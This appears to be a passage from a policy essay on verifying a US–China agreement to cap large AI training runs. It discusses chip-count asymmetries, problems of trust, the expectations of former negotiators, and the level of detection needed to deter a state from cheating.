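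A limit that applies equally to both countries can still favour the one with more chips. In the earlier example, China has 12 million of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents. Suppose the United States has the other 188 million and inspectors overlook 1% of the chips in each country. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take about four months on the overlooked Chinese chips and about eight days on the overlooked American ones. China would therefore need a much more accurate count of American chips than the United States would need of Chinese ones.

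A fairer deal might be unacceptable in Washington. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A appeals to China by sharing algorithms and giving Chinese companies time to catch up, the concessions American leaders are most likely to refuse. Beijing would see a deal that kept the American lead as containment. Better monitoring cannot solve this problem, because the problem comes from how the deal divides power between the two countries.

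Friedman also argues that verification could not remove the need for trust, because each government would still have to trust the first declarations, the monitoring equipment, the rules of evidence and whoever settled disputes. He suggests starting with narrow promises and limited inspections, and relaxing some export controls in return for compliance.

American behaviour could do more than any sensor to change Chinese minds. Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, said that substantive talks could begin only after the United States showed that its safety rules worked on its own companies. The most persuasive evidence would be an American regulator stopping a leading company's training run, or Chinese inspectors visiting a data centre in Texas on the same terms as American inspectors in Inner Mongolia. If the United States imposed new chip restrictions soon after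 China declared its chips, it would confirm Chinese suspicions.

### What former negotiators expect

People who have negotiated with China are doubtful about much smaller steps. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, polled experts who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. Of twelve possible topics for an AI safety dialogue, they gave only two a better than even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. Experts involved in unofficial talks on AI safety were more optimistic about nearly every topic.

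The poll measured opinions about talks, and an agreement with inspections would be harder to reach. The former officials may be too pessimistic, since they remember talks from before AI became so capable. But they have seen how such arrangements fail. In 2015 the two governments promised not to steal business secrets through hacking to help their own companies. Whether a hack broke the promise depended on the government's intent, and neither side trusted the other to judge that. A ban based on a number of operations avoids this particular problem.

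During the 2023 spy balloon crisis, the American defence secretary called his Chinese counterpart on an emergency line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. If China went two weeks without answering an American question about a suspected run, about half of the 29 days would have passed.

Kimmel still favours talks, starting with exchanges of information on shared dangers such as biological weapons. The former negotiators should become more hopeful if the new incident channel keeps working during a dispute over Taiwan or trade. If China suspends it, as it suspended several dialogues after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, their doubts will look justified.

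### Whether partial verification deters

Verification can also deter cheating that it might not catch. A violator has to pay for concealment and risk exposure, and the Congressional Research Service adds that hiding a weapon can make its owner less confident that it will work. An INF-era speech in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* argued that the ability to detect and respond to violations deters them.

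The nuclear record gives this view some support. Baker found no known case in which the strongest verification systems missed a major violation. These systems covered limits on the superpowers' weapons, the spread of the bomb to other countries, and nuclear tests. Some weaker, earlier systems did miss major violations. Nobody can count the violations that remain secret, or the ones that governments considered and abandoned.

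Critics in the 1980s, such as the Heritage Foundation, saw the record differently, arguing that the Soviet Union had repeatedly broken agreements and sometimes gained militarily, for example by developing the SS-25 missile despite the SALT II treaty. SIPRI's *Verification*, a 1985 book from a Stockholm peace research institute, helps reconcile the two views. It concluded that verification deters militarily important secret violations, but not small excesses or self-serving readings of vague rules. Clear definitions would therefore strengthen an AI agreement even without better sensors.

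How good detection has to be depends on what a cheat could win. Put simply, cheating is not worth the risk if:

chance of being stopped in time > gain from success ÷ (gain from success + loss if stopped)

If China would lose as much by being stopped as it would gain by succeeding, a chance of being stopped just above 50% should deter it from cheating. If it would gain ten times as much by succeeding as it would lose by being stopped, that chance would have to exceed 91%. A system with a 75% chance of stopping a large run might therefore deter China from seeking a temporary lead, but not from seeking permanent dominance.

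Researchers who rely on partial deterrence should change their minds if a single hidden run brings a lasting advantage. The most useful evidence would be how quickly companies match a rival's best model. If they keep doing so within months, cheating brings only a short lead, and a moderate chance of detection may be enough. If one company pulls steadily further ahead because its AI speeds up its own research, even a small chance of missing a hidden run could be too much.
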